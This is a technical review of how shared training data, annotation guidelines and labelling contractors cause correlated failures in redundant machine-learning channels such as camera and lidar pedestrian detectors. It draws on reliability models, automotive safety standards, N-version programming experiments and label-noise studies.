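# Shared training data, annotation guidelines and labelling vendors as common causes of failure in redundant machine-learning systems

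## Redundant channels, common-cause failure and how labelled data is made

Redundancy means giving one safety function to several components, called channels, so that a dangerous failure requires all of them to fail at once. Nuclear plants have relied on redundant channels for decades. Developers of self-driving vehicles now build them from machine-learning models, which learn their behaviour from examples instead of following written instructions.

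A car might have two neural networks that detect pedestrians. One processes camera images, and the other processes the point cloud from a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. The networks run on separate computers with separate power supplies, and the car brakes if either one detects a person. Both learned from recordings in which annotators employed by a single contractor had drawn a box around every pedestrian. The contractor's written rules might define a pedestrian as a person who stands or walks. The annotators would then leave out a driver kneeling beside a car to change a wheel, and both networks would learn to treat such a person as background, despite their separate sensors and computers.

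### The independence product rule

The case for redundancy rests on a multiplication. Let A be the event that the camera channel fails on an input drawn at random from those the car meets, and B the same for the lidar channel. The probability that both fail, the joint failure probability, is

Pr(A and B) = Pr(A | B) × Pr(B),

where Pr(A | B) is the probability that the camera channel fails given that the lidar channel has failed. If the channels fail independently, a lidar failure makes a camera failure no more likely, Pr(A | B) equals Pr(A), and the two small numbers multiply. Two channels that each fail on 1 input in 1,000 then fail together on 1 in 1,000,000. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of teaching slides on reliability, call the dependence positive when the joint probability exceeds this product.

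A little positive dependence undoes most of the gain. The beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975, shows how. It splits a channel's failures into a fraction β that strikes every channel at once and a remainder that is independent. Engineers normally apply it to failure rates over time. Carried over to failures per input, with each channel failing with probability p, it gives for two channels

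joint failure probability = βp + ((1 − β)p)².

With p at 1 in 1,000 and β at 10%, the probability that both channels fail is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher than under independence. Even a β of 1% raises it to roughly 1 in 91,000. If failures were independent, adding a third channel would lower the probability that all channels fail to 1 in a billion. With β at 10%, it stays at about 1 in 10,000, because the first term does not depend on the number of channels. The model crudely assumes that a common cause always makes every channel fail, whereas a labelling defect might affect only two of three. Researchers who test pairs of trained networks instead measure the error correlation, which is the Pearson correlation between the failure indicators of two channels and is zero if they fail independently.

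For conventional equipment, engineers often estimate β from a checklist. The one in IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, has 37 questions on physical design, analysis, human factors and environment. It gives values between 1% and 10% for sensors. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that the scores look arbitrary and are unexplained. None of the question groups covers training data.

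### Common causes and systematic failures

A common-cause failure is the failure of two or more channels from one shared cause. The wording varies across standards and textbooks, and IEC 61508 adds the condition that the whole system fails as a result. In a cascading failure, one component fails and causes the next to fail. Analysts divide the shared cause into a root cause, the most basic thing that went wrong, and a coupling factor, the property that exposes several channels to it. In the pedestrian example, the root cause is a definition that omits kneeling people, and the coupling factor is that both networks learned from labels made under that definition. An engineer can address the root cause by correcting the definition, or the coupling factor by having a second group label the lidar data under different rules.

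Duplicate hardware helps protect against random failures but not systematic ones. Random hardware failures come from wear and chance, as when a solder joint cracks or a memory cell flips. Their timing is unpredictable, but their rate can be measured over many parts, and two computers seldom fail in the same second unless heat, vibration or a common power supply affects both. Systematic failures come from a mistake in specification, design or manufacture. They recur whenever the triggering condition recurs, and a copy of the component contains the same mistake. A labelling defect causes systematic failures. It is present in the trained network from the first day, self-tests of the electronics can't detect it, and it affects both channels at the same moment because both sensors face the same kneeling driver.

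The car industry covers these problems in several standards. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), ISO 26262 covers functional safety, including systematic faults and random hardware faults. ISO 21448 adds functional insufficiencies, where nothing has broken but the system is still not good enough for its task. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts the ISO 26262 development cycle to AI. A network that has correctly learned bad labels is hard to classify under these standards. It does what its training data specified, and ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* (2018) excludes nominal performance from its scope. But the bad labelling rule is a development mistake that affects two supposedly independent channels, and Part 9 is the part of ISO 26262 that covers dependence between channels.

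### The data pipeline

Labelled data passes through eight steps on its way into a safety argument, and two channels can share something at every one of them.

Developers first define the operational design domain (ODD), which is the range of roads, weather, speeds and road users they build the system for. If the definition omits roadside repairs, neither channel's team will look for them. Test cars then collect recordings. If one fleet carries both sensors, the images and point clouds show the same streets at the same hours, and anything the fleet never drove past is missing from both.

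Next someone writes the annotation guideline, the rules that tell annotators what to label and how. For example, the rules specify whether a person pushing a bicycle counts as a pedestrian, how small a visible part of a body still gets a box, and how to treat a reflection in a shop window. Annotators then apply these rules to the recordings. A box forgotten at the end of a shift is a random label error, unrelated to the content of the input. A rule that excludes kneeling people produces a systematic label error, which recurs on every input of that kind. The working method can also cause the channels to share errors. If annotators draw each box once, in the point cloud, and software projects it into the camera image, the two channels share every label, and a forgotten box is missing from both. In pre-labelling, a model proposes the boxes and people accept or correct them, so one model's omissions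 can pass into both datasets.

Reviewers then check quality by comparing a sample of labels with the guideline, or by comparing several annotators' labels with one another. Both methods catch annotators' mistakes but not a bad rule in the guideline, because a label set that omits the kneeling driver follows the guideline and the annotators agree on it.

Developers then hold back some of the data for testing. They may also divide the training data into disjoint (non-overlapping) partitions and give one to each channel. The partitions contain different recordings but share the same ODD, fleet and guideline. In training, the channels can also use the same code, loss function (the formula that scores a network's mistakes) or starting network already trained on other data.

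The final step is a test on a verification dataset, which developers set aside during development and use to show that the system meets its requirements. The dataset's labels are used as ground truth, so an answer that matches a wrong label is scored as correct. If the same contractor labelled this dataset under the same guideline, a scene in which both networks miss the kneeling driver counts as two correct answers. The failure rates of 1 in 1,000 used in the multiplication then leave out these shared failures.

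### Dependent failure analysis under ISO 26262

Part 9 of ISO 26262 requires developers to look for links between channels. Clause 7 covers the analysis of dependent failures, and an annex gives a framework for identifying them. *ISO 26262 Definitions*, a help page from the software maker Ansys, defines dependent failures as those whose joint probability is not "the simple product of the unconditional probabilities of each of them". According to *ISO 26262 Independence and Related Terms*, from the consultancy exida, two elements are independent if no common-cause or cascading failure between them leads to the violation of a safety goal. The 2018 edition of the standard is still the published one, but a revision is at the working-draft stage.

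This analysis is important when a developer divides one demanding safety requirement between two redundant elements, which is called decomposition. ISO 26262 grades requirements by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding). Decomposition lets each element follow a lower grade if the two are sufficiently independent. A defect in shared labels would remove the justification for the lower grades.

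An analyst works through a list of possible causes, called dependent failure initiators, and checks whether each could disable both a function and the mechanism that protects it. Eclipse S-CORE, an open-source project for vehicle software, publishes its method and its list. Its *Concept Description* states that the objective is to show that dependent failures are absent. Most entries in its *DFA failure initiators* concern running software, such as shared libraries, corrupted messages and exhausted memory. The final group has four entries about development, which the project applies only where decomposition calls for diverse software.

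One of the four entries is the use of the same development approach, such as the same programming language. For labelling, the equivalents are the same guideline, list of object classes and annotation tool. A tool that rejects boxes below a certain size will remove distant pedestrians from both datasets, whoever operates it. The entry for the same personnel applies directly if one contractor's annotators or reviewers work for both channels. Hiring two contractors may not remove this dependence, because both can use the same subcontractor, and a developer might have to read the supplier agreements to find out.

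The checklist also lists a shared social and cultural context as a cause, even where the people differ. Annotators at two firms in one city may never have seen a mobility scooter in traffic, so both groups may label its rider as a motorcyclist. Comparing the two firms' guidelines would not reveal the cause, because no written rule led to the error. The last entry, development fault, covers human error, insufficient qualification and insufficient methods. In labelling, these would include an oversight by the guideline's author, annotators who never learned to interpret point clouds, and a quality check that measures only agreement.

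The list has no separate entry for training data or labels, although the project invites users to extend it. Every entry, from shared libraries to shared culture, is rated "medium" in importance, so the ratings don't help an analyst decide which dependency to remove first.

### The claim in ISO/IEC TR 5469

Labelling appears in ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces the report unchanged. Clause 10.2 describes three architectures for systems that contain AI: a conventional back-up, a supervisor that confines the AI to safe actions, and redundant machine-learning channels with a voter that combines their outputs.

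For redundant channels, clause 10.2.4 advises adding diversity to make systematic failures less likely, and lists eight forms of it:

- different teams
- separate labelling rules
- different problem formulations
- different training data
- diverse hardware
- diverse sensing
- diverse methods of self-checking
- diverse AI technology

Egawa and Mariani (2022), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, presented the same eight forms while the report was still a draft. The car with the camera and the lidar has diverse sensing, and its developer could also claim different teams if separate groups built its networks, but it has one set of labelling rules. The clause doesn't rank the eight forms or estimate how much dependence each removes, so a developer could use several of them and still leave the kneeling driver undetected. The clause ends by advising that any claim of freedom from common-cause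 failures be based on verification and validation and demonstrated through simulation.

ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification in several parts, is being developed to succeed TR 5469. BSI, the British standards body, says it is needed because existing functional safety standards do not comprehensively address AI, and notes that ISO/PAS 8800 already drew on TR 5469. Part 1 will set requirements where TR 5469 only describes options. No part appears to have been published yet. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* entry for Part 1 lists it as a project in progress. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, a collection of application examples, was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. The public summaries list architectures among the subjects but do not mention diversity or labelling, so clause 10.2.4 remains the current text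 on the point.

One sentence in that clause, about N-version programming for neural networks, goes well beyond the list. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program and the system compares the outputs. According to the clause, if developers train several models independently, "these models are unlikely to produce erroneous results for the same test ...". The clause cites a workshop paper for this. Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2019), in *NV-DNN*, had used the same words, but as a hypothesis. They tested it on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and varied the training, the network and the data. Redundancy improved fault tolerance. Independent training data did the most to reduce the faults the models shared, so the sentence in the clause holds better for some kinds of independence than for others. Each benchmark also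 has a single set of labels, so models trained on it share whatever rule the labellers followed.

If the claim carries over to safety-critical systems, independently developed channels should rarely fail on the same input, ideally as rarely as the product rule predicts. Ten cases test the claim. The earliest is a 1980s experiment in which people wrote the independent versions by hand.

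## The Knight–Leveson experiment and the models of coincident failure

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported the first large experiment designed to test whether separately written programs fail independently. Industry was already using multi-version programming. Two different programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, and another pair handled points and signals for Swedish State Railways around Gothenburg. In two earlier experiments, researchers had counted an output as correct whenever both programs produced it, so they would have counted a mistake common to both as correct.

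### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system. The program receives up to 100 points representing radar echoes and checks fifteen geometric conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. It then decides whether to launch an interceptor. The problem came from an aerospace company, and another research group had already used it and found ambiguities, so Knight and Leveson rewrote the specification to remove them.

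Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with one another and answered questions by email. Each student received fifteen worked examples for debugging. Each finished program then had to pass a different set of 200 random test cases, because a common set might have filtered the same faults out of all the programs.

The accepted programs ran on the same one million random inputs. Each program produced 241 results per input, and Knight and Leveson recorded a failure if any result differed from that of a reference program that had already undergone several million tests. The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, the average program failed on about 700 inputs, and the worst failed on 9,656. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight failed, whereas only about 126 such inputs would be expected from the individual failure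 rates if failures were independent. The test statistic was 100.5, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

Programs written on different campuses failed on the same inputs. Program 20, from Irvine, failed on 936 inputs, including all 323 on which program 8, from Virginia, failed. If the two programs had failed independently, the expected overlap would have been less than one input.

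Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of them involved two or more programs. Several students tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle between them is zero, and forgot that the angle can also be 180 degrees. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. In Knight and Leveson's opinion, none of the shared faults came from an ambiguity or gap in the specification. The students, who had no contact with each other, had made the same mistakes in geometry and numerical analysis.

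### The objections and the reply

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the two researchers who had proposed N-version programming, and from his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Knight and Leveson quoted these objections and answered them one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after first presenting their results in July 1985.

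The critics held that a disciplined development process would have removed most of the faults, and that 200 acceptance tests were far too few. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had tested their own programs beforehand and that the acceptance test only screened entries for the experiment. The students' programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, while programs from one of Kelly's UCLA experiments had failed on 27%, although Kelly may have chosen harder inputs. Testers can also overlook the same cases as programmers, and Knight and Leveson cited a study of eight programs in which even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind correlated failures.

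The UCLA group cited its own later experiment with six programs, in which the developers removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair of them was identical. Knight and Leveson answered that independence is a property of failures, so a count of faults can't establish it. Many of the faults behind their own coincident failures looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs. The UCLA group had not published the failure rates needed for a statistical test.

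Avizienis and Lyu also thought the problem was too small to allow much diversity, with a specification of six pages compared with 64 at UCLA. Both were small by industrial standards, and the UCLA specification prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left its programmers less room to differ. Both groups used students. In the Knight–Leveson experiment, a participant with more than ten years of professional experience wrote a program whose failures correlated with those of a program by a student who had none.

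A NASA experiment is stronger evidence than these exchanges. Teams at four universities wrote 20 programs using a method close to UCLA's, and the researchers, who included Kelly, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. Neither experiment shows how strong the dependence would be in a large industrial project, and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they used.

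### The repetition with coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI agents that write and debug software on their own. They replaced the 27 students with 69 combinations drawn from five agent systems, 23 language models (among them Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) and three programming languages. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed 200 acceptance cases. In a million further tests, 27 of the 48 never failed and the worst failed on 10,469 inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently.

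Two programs often failed on the same inputs even when they were written in different languages or by different agent systems. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 81 of 146 pairs written in different languages had an error correlation of exactly 1, meaning that their failures coincided on every input, as did 87 of 158 pairs from different agent systems.

Most of the shared failures involved two of the fifteen conditions, both about whether three points fit inside a circle. The correct test uses the smallest circle that encloses the points. Many agents instead computed the circle that passes through all three, which is larger if the triangle has an obtuse angle. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to hard or ambiguous passages in the specification. But they also list training text among the things the models share, and their design can't separate the two causes.

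Redundancy still reduced failures when Ron and colleagues took majority votes in all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The mean fell from 387 failures for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of groups never failed. Based on the individual failure rates, the mean for a group would have been below one if the programs had failed independently.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from a broader test, in which twelve language models wrote solutions to 224 programming problems in five languages. On ordinary test inputs, 66% of pairs of solutions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. On edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, the share rose to 72%. Voting among five solutions achieved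 44% of the reliability gain that independent failures would have given, and only 24% when all five came from the same model.

### The Eckhardt–Lee model

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) presents a model that explains how programs can fail together even if their programmers never meet. The model starts from the fact that some inputs are harder to handle than others.

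A given development process could produce many different programs, each with its own probability. The difficulty function θ(x) is the probability that a program drawn from this population fails on input x. For a neural network, the population is all the networks that one data source, architecture and training procedure could produce.

Now draw two programs independently and give both the input x. Each fails with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². The system doesn't know in advance which input it will meet, so call the next one X and write E for the average over all inputs, weighted by how often they occur. Then

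joint failure probability = E[θ(X)²].

The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. Rearranged, this gives

joint failure probability = (E[θ(X)])² + Var[θ(X)].

E[θ(X)] is the failure probability of an average program, so the product rule predicts that two programs fail together with probability (E[θ(X)])². The variance measures how much difficulty differs from input to input. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Two programs from the same process therefore fail together, on average, at least as often as the product rule predicts.

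Eckhardt and Lee use coins to explain how the programs can fail independently on each input but dependently overall. Under one condition, two coins each land tails with probability 0.4, and under another, with probability 0.6. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time. If the coins were independent overall, both would land tails with probability 0.25, but the actual probability is the average of 0.16 and 0.36, which is 0.26. When one coin lands tails, the second condition is more likely, so the other coin is more likely to land tails too. Similarly, the failure of one channel is evidence that the input is hard.

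The published 1986 counts imply that an average pair of the 27 programs failed together on about 13 of the million inputs, while the squared mean gives about 0.5. Nearly all the joint failures therefore came from the variance. A pair still failed together about 50 times less often than a single program failed, so the second program was useful.

Extra channels don't solve the problem. Eckhardt and Lee worked through a hypothetical population of programs that fail on an average of 2 inputs in 10,000, with no single input causing more than 10% of them to fail. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote among five would bring the failure probability below 1 in a billion, but because inputs vary in difficulty, it takes seventeen. If some inputs cause more than half of the population to fail, each additional voter makes the majority more likely to be wrong on those inputs. A labelling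 rule that nearly every network learns creates such inputs. The car from the first section brakes if any one channel detects a person, so it tolerates more channel failures than a majority vote would, but on an input with a difficulty of 1 all its channels fail, however many there are.

### The Littlewood–Miller extension

Eckhardt and Lee drew both programs from one population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed two processes, A and B, each with its own difficulty function. On input x both programs now fail with probability θ_A(x) × θ_B(x), and averaging over inputs gives

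joint failure probability = E[θ_A(X)] × E[θ_B(X)] + Cov[θ_A(X), θ_B(X)].

The covariance replaces the variance. It is positive if inputs that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. When it is negative, the two channels fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. In the extreme case, where every input has zero difficulty for at least one process, the channels never fail together, although each fails on some inputs.

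The model allows two networks from different processes to have a negative covariance but does not guarantee it. Two data sources can differ on many inputs and still share enough hard ones to leave the covariance positive. Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch (2023), in *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity*, apply the model to neural networks, whose design choices they trace to the architecture, the data and the optimisation method. They overstate the result when they say that if two methods have different difficulty functions, the expected failures will be negatively correlated.

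### Common influences and shared training data

Both models assume that the two developments are completely separate. In *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, Salako and Strigini (2013) dropped this assumption. They define a random common influence as anything that affects both developments and could have turned out differently, such as the choice of compiler or test cases, and show that it adds another term to the joint failure probability. They do not discuss training data, but the corresponding formula for a shared dataset follows from the law of total variance.

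Let D be a dataset from a given source. The source is everything that stays the same from one delivery to the next, such as the fleet, the annotation guideline and the contractor. The deliveries vary because the cars drive on different days and the annotators make different mistakes. Let θ(x; d) be the probability that a network trained on a specific dataset d fails on input x. Once d is fixed, only the training run is random, for instance in its starting weights and the order of the examples. Averaging θ(x; D) over all datasets that the source might deliver gives the ordinary difficulty θ(x).

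Suppose two channels train separately on the same dataset d. They fail together on x with probability θ(x; d)². Averaged over inputs and datasets, this is E[θ(X; D)²], which equals the squared mean plus the variance of θ(X; D). That variance has two origins, the input and the dataset, and the law of total variance separates them:

Var[θ(X; D)] = Var[θ(X)] + E[Var(θ(X; D) | X)].

The last expression is the variance between datasets for a fixed input, averaged over inputs. For two channels with one dataset, therefore,

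joint failure probability = (E[θ(X)])² + Var[θ(X)] + E[Var(θ(X; D) | X)].

The three terms are the squared mean difficulty, the variance of difficulty across inputs, and the average variance due to which dataset was drawn. If each channel instead gets its own dataset, drawn independently from the same source, both channels fail on x with probability θ(x)². This removes the third term and leaves the other two unchanged.

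Which term of this formula a defect contributes to depends on whether it recurs from one delivery to the next. If an annotator forgets a box, a second delivery is unlikely to repeat the mistake, so it contributes mainly to the dataset variance, and separate datasets help. A guideline that excludes kneeling people affects every delivery. Networks miss the kneeling driver whichever dataset they are trained on, so the dataset variance for that input is close to zero. The whole effect lies in the variance across inputs, and a second delivery under the same guideline does not reduce it.

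A camera network and a lidar network have different difficulty functions, so covariances replace both variances in the formula. It then contains the covariance of the two difficulty functions across inputs, plus their average covariance due to the shared dataset. Salako and Strigini point out that the covariance from a common influence can be negative, and separating the developments would then make joint failure more likely. They expect it to be positive when an influence helps or harms both developments alike, as a change in the delivery deadline would. Missing boxes in a shared dataset plausibly harm both networks in this way.

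They also prove that replacing a common influence with two independent ones never raises the expected joint failure probability, provided the two processes are statistically identical and each channel's own failure behaviour stays the same. Disjoint partitions can break the second condition, because splitting one data pool in half gives each channel fewer examples, which can raise the difficulty of many inputs. A split by recording can also put two scenes from one rainy afternoon into different partitions, so the partitions aren't independent draws. A later experiment with separately trained networks provides some measurements of how much such splits help in practice.

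Using two sources has firmer support. If two networks from source A would fail together as often as two from source B, then one network from each would fail together no more often than either pair, because the product of two numbers never exceeds the average of their squares. Littlewood and Miller proved this result about joint failure for isolated developments, and Salako and Strigini proved it for developments with common influences. A developer with no reason to prefer either source for both channels should therefore use one of each.

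But complete isolation is not always best. If one contractor asks whether a kneeling person counts as a pedestrian, the developer can send the answer to both contractors. This gives both datasets the same view of the problem, including any mistake in it, but also fills a gap in each. Salako and Strigini describe the same trade-off for corrections to a software specification. Their model gives no general answer, because the outcome depends on how much each channel improves.

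### A worked example

Suppose a network fails with probability 0.5 on a hard 1% of inputs and with probability 0.001 on the rest. Its average failure probability is

0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00599,

and the product rule predicts that two such networks fail together on 0.00599² of inputs, or about 36 in a million. For two networks with separate datasets from the same source, the actual figure is

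0.01 × 0.5² + 0.99 × 0.001² = 0.0025,

or about 2,500 in a million. This is 70 times the prediction, and practically all of it comes from the hard 1%.

With a shared dataset, the number of joint failures depends on why the failure probability on hard scenes is 0.5. Suppose the contractor gives each delivery to one of two teams, and only one team labels the hard scenes correctly. Networks trained on the other team's labels always fail on those scenes, and the rest never do. Two channels that share a dataset then fail together on the hard scenes half the time, which makes about 5,000 joint failures in a million inputs. Separate deliveries halve this to 2,500. But if every delivery mixes good and bad labels so that each network has an even chance of failing on a hard scene, the dataset variance is zero, and shared and separate deliveries both give 2,500.

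If a second source has the same failure rates but its hard 1% of scenes doesn't overlap with the first's, both networks fail on a scene that is hard for only one of them with probability 0.5 × 0.001. The total then drops to about 11 joint failures in a million, less than a third of the independence prediction. But if half of the hard scenes are hard for both sources, joint failures rise to about 1,256 in a million, 35 times the prediction. The rate stays below the prediction only if the sources share fewer than 1 in 100 of their hard scenes.

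| Training data of the two channels | Joint failures per million inputs | Multiple of the independence prediction | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared dataset, from one of the two labelling teams | 5,001 | 139 | 0.83 |
| Separate datasets, same source | 2,501 | 70 | 0.41 |
| Two sources, half of the hard inputs in common | 1,256 | 35 | 0.20 |
| Independence prediction | 36 | 1 | 0 |
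| Two sources, no hard inputs in common | 11 | 0.3 | −0.004 |

An error correlation of 0.20 here means 35 times as many joint failures as the product rule predicts, although the correlation might look modest in a test report.

### What the models assume and why difficulty is hard to estimate

The models apply probability to systematic failures. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) justifies this on the grounds that the next input is uncertain. A network may miss every kneeling driver, but nobody can predict when the car will next encounter one. The formulas therefore need a fixed distribution of inputs. If the car moves to a city where roadside repairs are common, the joint failure probability changes even though the networks are the same.

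The results are also averages over all the pairs that the processes could produce, so a particular pair can do much better or worse. Two networks from the same source may fail on entirely different inputs, and only tests of that pair would show it.

Another assumption is that only the influences in the formula link the two training runs. Channels that start from the same pretrained network violate this assumption, and the formula then needs a separate term for that network, as it does for the dataset.

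Finally, measuring coincident failures requires knowing what counts as a failure. Knight and Leveson acknowledged that they would have missed a fault common to all 27 programs and the reference program. They considered this very unlikely, and such a fault would only have strengthened their conclusion. The problem is more serious for a verification dataset labelled under the same guideline as the training data. The measured difficulty of a kneeling driver in that dataset would be close to 0, while the true difficulty is close to 1.

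Even with correct test labels, the difficulty function is hard to estimate. Testing one network on x shows only whether that network fails, so a developer needs many networks from the same process to estimate θ(x). Eckhardt and Lee found little evidence to base an estimate on, and Salako and Strigini write that such functions can't usually be estimated in practice. Retraining a network is cheaper than hiring another programmer, so a developer could train 50 networks on one dataset and count how many fail on each test input. But this estimates only θ(x; d), for that dataset. Estimating the variance between datasets requires several deliveries with new recordings and labels, and estimating the covariance between two sources requires data from both.

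Testing requires more scenes when hard inputs are rare. If 1 in 100,000 of the scenes a car encounters is hard, a random test set of 100,000 scenes contains one hard scene on average, and often none. A developer who already suspects that scenes with kneeling drivers are hard can collect them deliberately, but can't do the same for hard inputs nobody has thought of. Researchers can avoid part of the problem by corrupting the labels of an existing dataset themselves, because they then know which inputs are affected and how.

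## Experiments with random and systematic label errors

In most of these experiments, researchers take a dataset they trust, change some of the training labels and leave the test labels alone. They then measure how much the changes reduce accuracy on the test set. Which labels they change affects the results more than how many they change.

### Diluting correct labels with random ones

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, kept every correctly labelled image and added copies with random labels. With 100 random labels for each correct one, a network trained on MNIST still recognised 91% of the test digits. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 85% with ten random labels per correct one. On ImageNet, with five random labels per correct one, the network's top five guesses included the correct class 70% of the time.

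Counting the labels helps explain the MNIST result. With ten digits, about 10 of every 100 random labels are right by chance. Adding the one guaranteed label means that about 11 out of 101 name the correct digit, while each wrong digit gets about 10. A network can learn from this small difference if it has enough data. Rolnick and colleagues suggest that this works because training averages many small adjustments, so those from random labels roughly cancel out while those from correct labels add up. More noise therefore requires more data. With 10 random labels per correct one, a network needed 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, and with 50 it needed 10,000.

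The researchers also tested structured errors by adding 20 noisy labels for each correct one and skewing the wrong labels towards particular digits, such as those most easily confused with the correct digit. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the correct one.

In all these experiments, label errors could depend on an image's class but not on anything else in the image. A 7 with a crossbar was as likely to get a wrong label as a 7 without one. A guideline that excludes kneeling people, by contrast, causes every kneeling pedestrian to be mislabelled and doesn't affect the labels of other pedestrians.

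### The most frequent label

Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018), in *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN*, explain why this difference matters. They compared neural networks with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which finds the training examples most similar to a new input and returns their most common label. The networks' output probabilities roughly matched the mix of labels among similar training examples, so the networks too usually returned the most common label.

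Random errors are spread across all neighbourhoods of similar examples and seldom change which label is most frequent in any of them. When Drory and colleagues drew the wrong labels evenly from all classes, accuracy fell noticeably only as the share of changed labels approached 90%. When they gave each class a single wrong counterpart, the wrong label became more frequent than the correct one once about 50% of labels were changed, and the network then learned the wrong label.

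A systematic labelling error affects a whole group of similar inputs. Drory and colleagues give the example of an annotator who marks every poodle as a cat. To imitate this, they clustered similar images within each class and gave every image in one cluster the same wrong label. Changing 20% of the MNIST labels this way reduced accuracy to about 80%, while changing 20% at random left it near 100%. The loss matches the share of test digits that resemble the mislabelled ones. Collecting more poodle images would not help if the same annotator labelled them.

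*Improving Training on Noisy Stuctured Labels* (Abid and Zou, 2020) shows the tipping point on street scenes. Abid and Zou took Cityscapes, a set of images from German and neighbouring cities with a class label for every pixel, and relabelled all vehicles as road in a share of the training images. They scored networks by the overlap between predicted and true areas, where 1 is perfect. A network trained on correct labels scored 0.79. With vehicles mislabelled in half of the images, the score fell to 0.69, and adding a small set of correctly labelled images restored it to 0.79. With vehicles mislabelled in three quarters of the images, the score fell to 0.55, and adding the correct images raised it only to 0.56. The extra images tipped the balance towards the correct label in the first case but not in the second. A small second network, trained on the correct images to repair the first one's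 output, did much better and reached 0.76, but it can only learn to repair errors for which someone has supplied correct labels.

The same arithmetic applies to annotators. Suppose three people label each image, each forgets a given pedestrian 10% of the time, independently of the others, and the developer keeps the majority answer. The majority is wrong if at least two of them forget, which happens with probability

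3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

A majority vote among three annotators cuts the error from 10% to 2.8%, and five annotators would cut it to 0.9%. If the guideline excludes kneeling people, however, all three annotators leave out a kneeling driver, so the vote is unanimous and adding annotators who follow the same rule does not correct the error.

### Errors that depend on the input

Annotators overlook people who are small, dimly lit or half hidden, and different annotators tend to overlook the same ones. Many human errors are like this, neither purely random nor caused by a written rule. Researchers call them instance-dependent, because their probability depends on the individual input and not only on its class.

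Voting removes far fewer of these errors, for the same reason that redundant programs reduce failures less than the product rule predicts. Suppose each annotator misses 80% of the pedestrians in a hard tenth of cases and 2% in the rest, which again averages about 10%. A majority of three is then wrong in 9.1% of cases instead of 2.8%. In the hard tenth, voting raises the error rate from 80% to 90%.

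*Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* (2020) compares four types of label error on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. One type, feature-dependent error, is a form of instance-dependent error. To create it, the experiment used a trained network to find the items that most resembled another class, then gave them that class's label. The experiment put the same type of error into the training set and the validation set, which developers use to monitor training, but kept the test set clean. The results below are for 35% of the labels changed.

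| Type of error | What a wrong label depends on | Accuracy on the validation set, with the same errors | Accuracy on the clean test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Chance alone | 58% | 89% |
| Class-dependent | The true class | 60% | 89% |
| Locally concentrated | The cluster of similar images | 60% | 83% |
| Feature-dependent | Resemblance to another class | 83% | 76% |

Feature-dependent errors did the most harm but gave the best validation score, because the network learned the errors and the validation labels contained them too. A developer with only these validation sets would have picked the worst of the four networks. Under uniform errors, accuracy rose from 82% with a tenth of the data to 89% with all of it, but under feature-dependent errors it stayed between 75% and 77%.

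The concentrated errors did less damage than Drory and colleagues' reasoning suggests, since losing every mislabelled cluster would leave 65%. The two experiments formed their clusters differently. On CIFAR-100, a harder set of photographs in 100 classes, concentrated errors did the most harm of the four types of error.

Artificial errors may also differ from those people make. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) points out that a common method for generating instance-dependent errors uses randomly chosen directions in the data, so the errors may not match the mistakes of human experts. The paper instead generates errors from a model's predictions and uncertainty.

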